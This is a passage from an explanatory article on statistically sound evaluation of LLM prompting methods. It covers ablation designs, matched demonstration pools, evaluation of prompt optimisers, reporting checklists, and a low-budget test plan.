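The estimates also help in planning a larger test. Doubling the number of draws would lower the standard error from 1.19 to about 1.06, and doubling the number of questions would lower it to about 1.01. Neither change alone would separate a 2-point effect from zero. Doubling both would lower it to about 0.84, which is enough, but would take four times the compute.

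The total gain of 9 points is much clearer. Its standard error is 1.9 points from the questions and 0.34 from the draws, giving an interval from 4.6 to 13.4. The testers can conclude that the full method beats the old prompt on questions like these. They can't tell whether the new instruction helps someone who already has the demonstrations, because the test could reliably detect only an effect of about 3.3 points or more.

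### What other results would mean

| Result | Explanation it favours | What remains possible | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline with demonstrations matches the full method, and the instruction alone matches the baseline | The demonstrations produced the gain | The instruction has an effect too small to detect | Shuffle the labels under the old instruction |
| The instruction alone matches the full method, and the demonstrations do not help the baseline | The instruction produced the gain | The instruction contains task facts or hidden examples | Add those facts or examples to the old instruction |
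| Each change helps alone, but using both adds little | The two changes overlap | The remaining questions are too hard for any prompt | Remove the quoted clauses from the demonstrations |
| Neither change helps alone, but the two together do | The changes work only in combination | The interaction is due to chance | Repeat all four conditions with new questions and draws |
| Shuffling the labels changes nothing, and both versions beat the instruction alone | The demonstrations helped through their format or typical inputs | Correct labels matter on less familiar tasks | Describe the format in the instruction and drop the demonstrations |
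| The equal-cost baseline matches the full method | Extra computation is enough to produce the gain | The method corrects different questions from voting | Compare voting with and without the method at a larger equal budget |

"Matches" here should mean that the interval around the difference excludes any gap large enough to matter.

The invented results fit the overlap pattern best, but the evidence is weak because the interaction combines four noisy scores. If the interaction's standard error is 1.8 points, its interval runs from −7.1 to 1.1. That range includes zero, so the testers can't be sure that the changes overlap.

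An answer leaked into the new instruction would look like an instruction effect, so none of the patterns would reveal it. The separate contracts are meant to prevent such leaks.

### Methods that choose the demonstrations

When a method's purpose is to choose the demonstrations, the comparison should match the pool of labelled data. If the demonstrations themselves were held fixed, every condition would contain the method's own choice, and the comparison couldn't measure the effect of that choice. Each method receives the same labelled questions and the same budget for trying out prompts, then picks its own eight demonstrations. The instruction, scorer and test questions stay the same.

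*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) applies this principle to prompt optimisers. Every optimiser starts with the same prompt and task description and has the same budget, model settings and data splits, but uses its own search procedure.

Suppose the contract testers draw ten pools of 100 labelled questions. Accuracy averages 75.0% with eight demonstrations picked at random from each pool, and 78.0% with demonstrations chosen by a new selection method. In a third condition, the testers try 20 random sets from each pool, score them on the rest of that pool and keep the best. Accuracy then averages 77.5%. If the new method also tried 20 sets, only 0.5 points of its 3-point gain are an advantage over trial and error with the same labels. The testers now calculate the standard error across pools instead of draws.

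The test now evaluates the search procedure rather than the winning prompt from one search. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity to measure as the average score on new questions if someone reruns the search with a given budget and uses whatever prompt it returns.

The paper's own protocol, SIREN, evaluates only the shortlist from a finished search. It repeatedly splits a separate set of questions, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. Because the shortlist is fixed, the confidence intervals don't account for the chance that another search would find different candidates. The weights in the main experiments also differ little between candidates. A candidate that scores 80% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 70%, so the result is closer to the shortlist's average than to the winner's score.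 Repeating the whole search on several pools takes more computation but measures the search procedure directly.

### What published checklists cover

Published guidance covers parts of this design. The closest precedent for matched demonstrations is *FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for few-shot learning. *FLEX* recommends giving every method the same randomly drawn sets of examples and publishing the result for each set, so that others can run paired tests. It also rules out extra validation data, because it gives methods that use it an unfair advantage.

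Newer guidance is broader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep scoring identical across conditions and to tune prompts on separate data. NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft of similar voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. Under a conference checklist reproduced in *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), authors should state which sources of variation their error bars capture. In the contract example, they would have to say whether the interval includes variation from the draws.

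Papers often report too little for these comparisons. In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) found no established standard for reporting how researchers in that field design and test prompts. They reviewed 286 papers from three leading conferences. About 70% printed the exact prompts and 44% reported results for several prompt versions, but only 16% gave the exact model version. Of the reviewers surveyed, 82% considered that detail essential.

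Medicine has checklists for research on language models, but a checklist doesn't ensure that authors follow it. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found full prompts in 41% of 246 radiology studies. The share fell from 52% before one major checklist was published to 30% afterwards. The later studies all appeared within about five months of the checklist, so many were probably finished before their authors could use it.

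### A version for a small budget

The full design takes 19,200 model calls. The International Network says it is still an open question what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise. If the full design is too large to run, the two conditions to keep when testing a claim about an instruction are the baseline with demonstrations and the full method.

1. Write down the main comparison and the scoring rule.
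2. Draw ten sets of eight demonstrations, and assign each set to 40 of the 400 test questions.
3. Run both conditions once on every question, with the same demonstrations for that question in each.
4. Count the recovered and lost questions, and calculate the interval with the ten draws as clusters.
5. Read every answer whose result changed.

This takes 800 calls. If 9% of results change, the total standard error is about 1.7 points, combining 1.5 from the questions and about 0.8 from the draws. The test can then reliably detect an effect of nearly 5 points. The full design can detect an effect of 3.3 points but takes more than 20 times as many calls. The last step is to read about 36 pairs of answers, which is often enough to spot a scoring fault.

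Spreading the questions over ten draws costs no more than using one draw for all of them. Asking the same question repeatedly is usually a poorer use of money. When Messing simulated tests on MMLU with a fixed budget, asking each question three times under one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and then prompt wordings. That result is for a model's overall accuracy. In a paired comparison, much of the variation between questions cancels out, so the number of draws can matter more.

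Standard splits can also leave too small a test set when testers have few labelled questions. The International Network suggests a rule of thumb of 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 500 questions, that leaves 100 to 150 for the test, too few to detect a gain much below 7 points even with a single draw. If the prompt is already finished, nearly all the questions outside the demonstrations can go into the test.

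Any money left over could pay for tests on a second model. Marchenko and Somov took four optimised prompts that had significantly improved one model's accuracy on its weakest group of questions, and ran them unchanged on two other models. None of the gains held on either model, and three of the eight results were significant losses. The extra runs cost less than $2.50 per benchmark.
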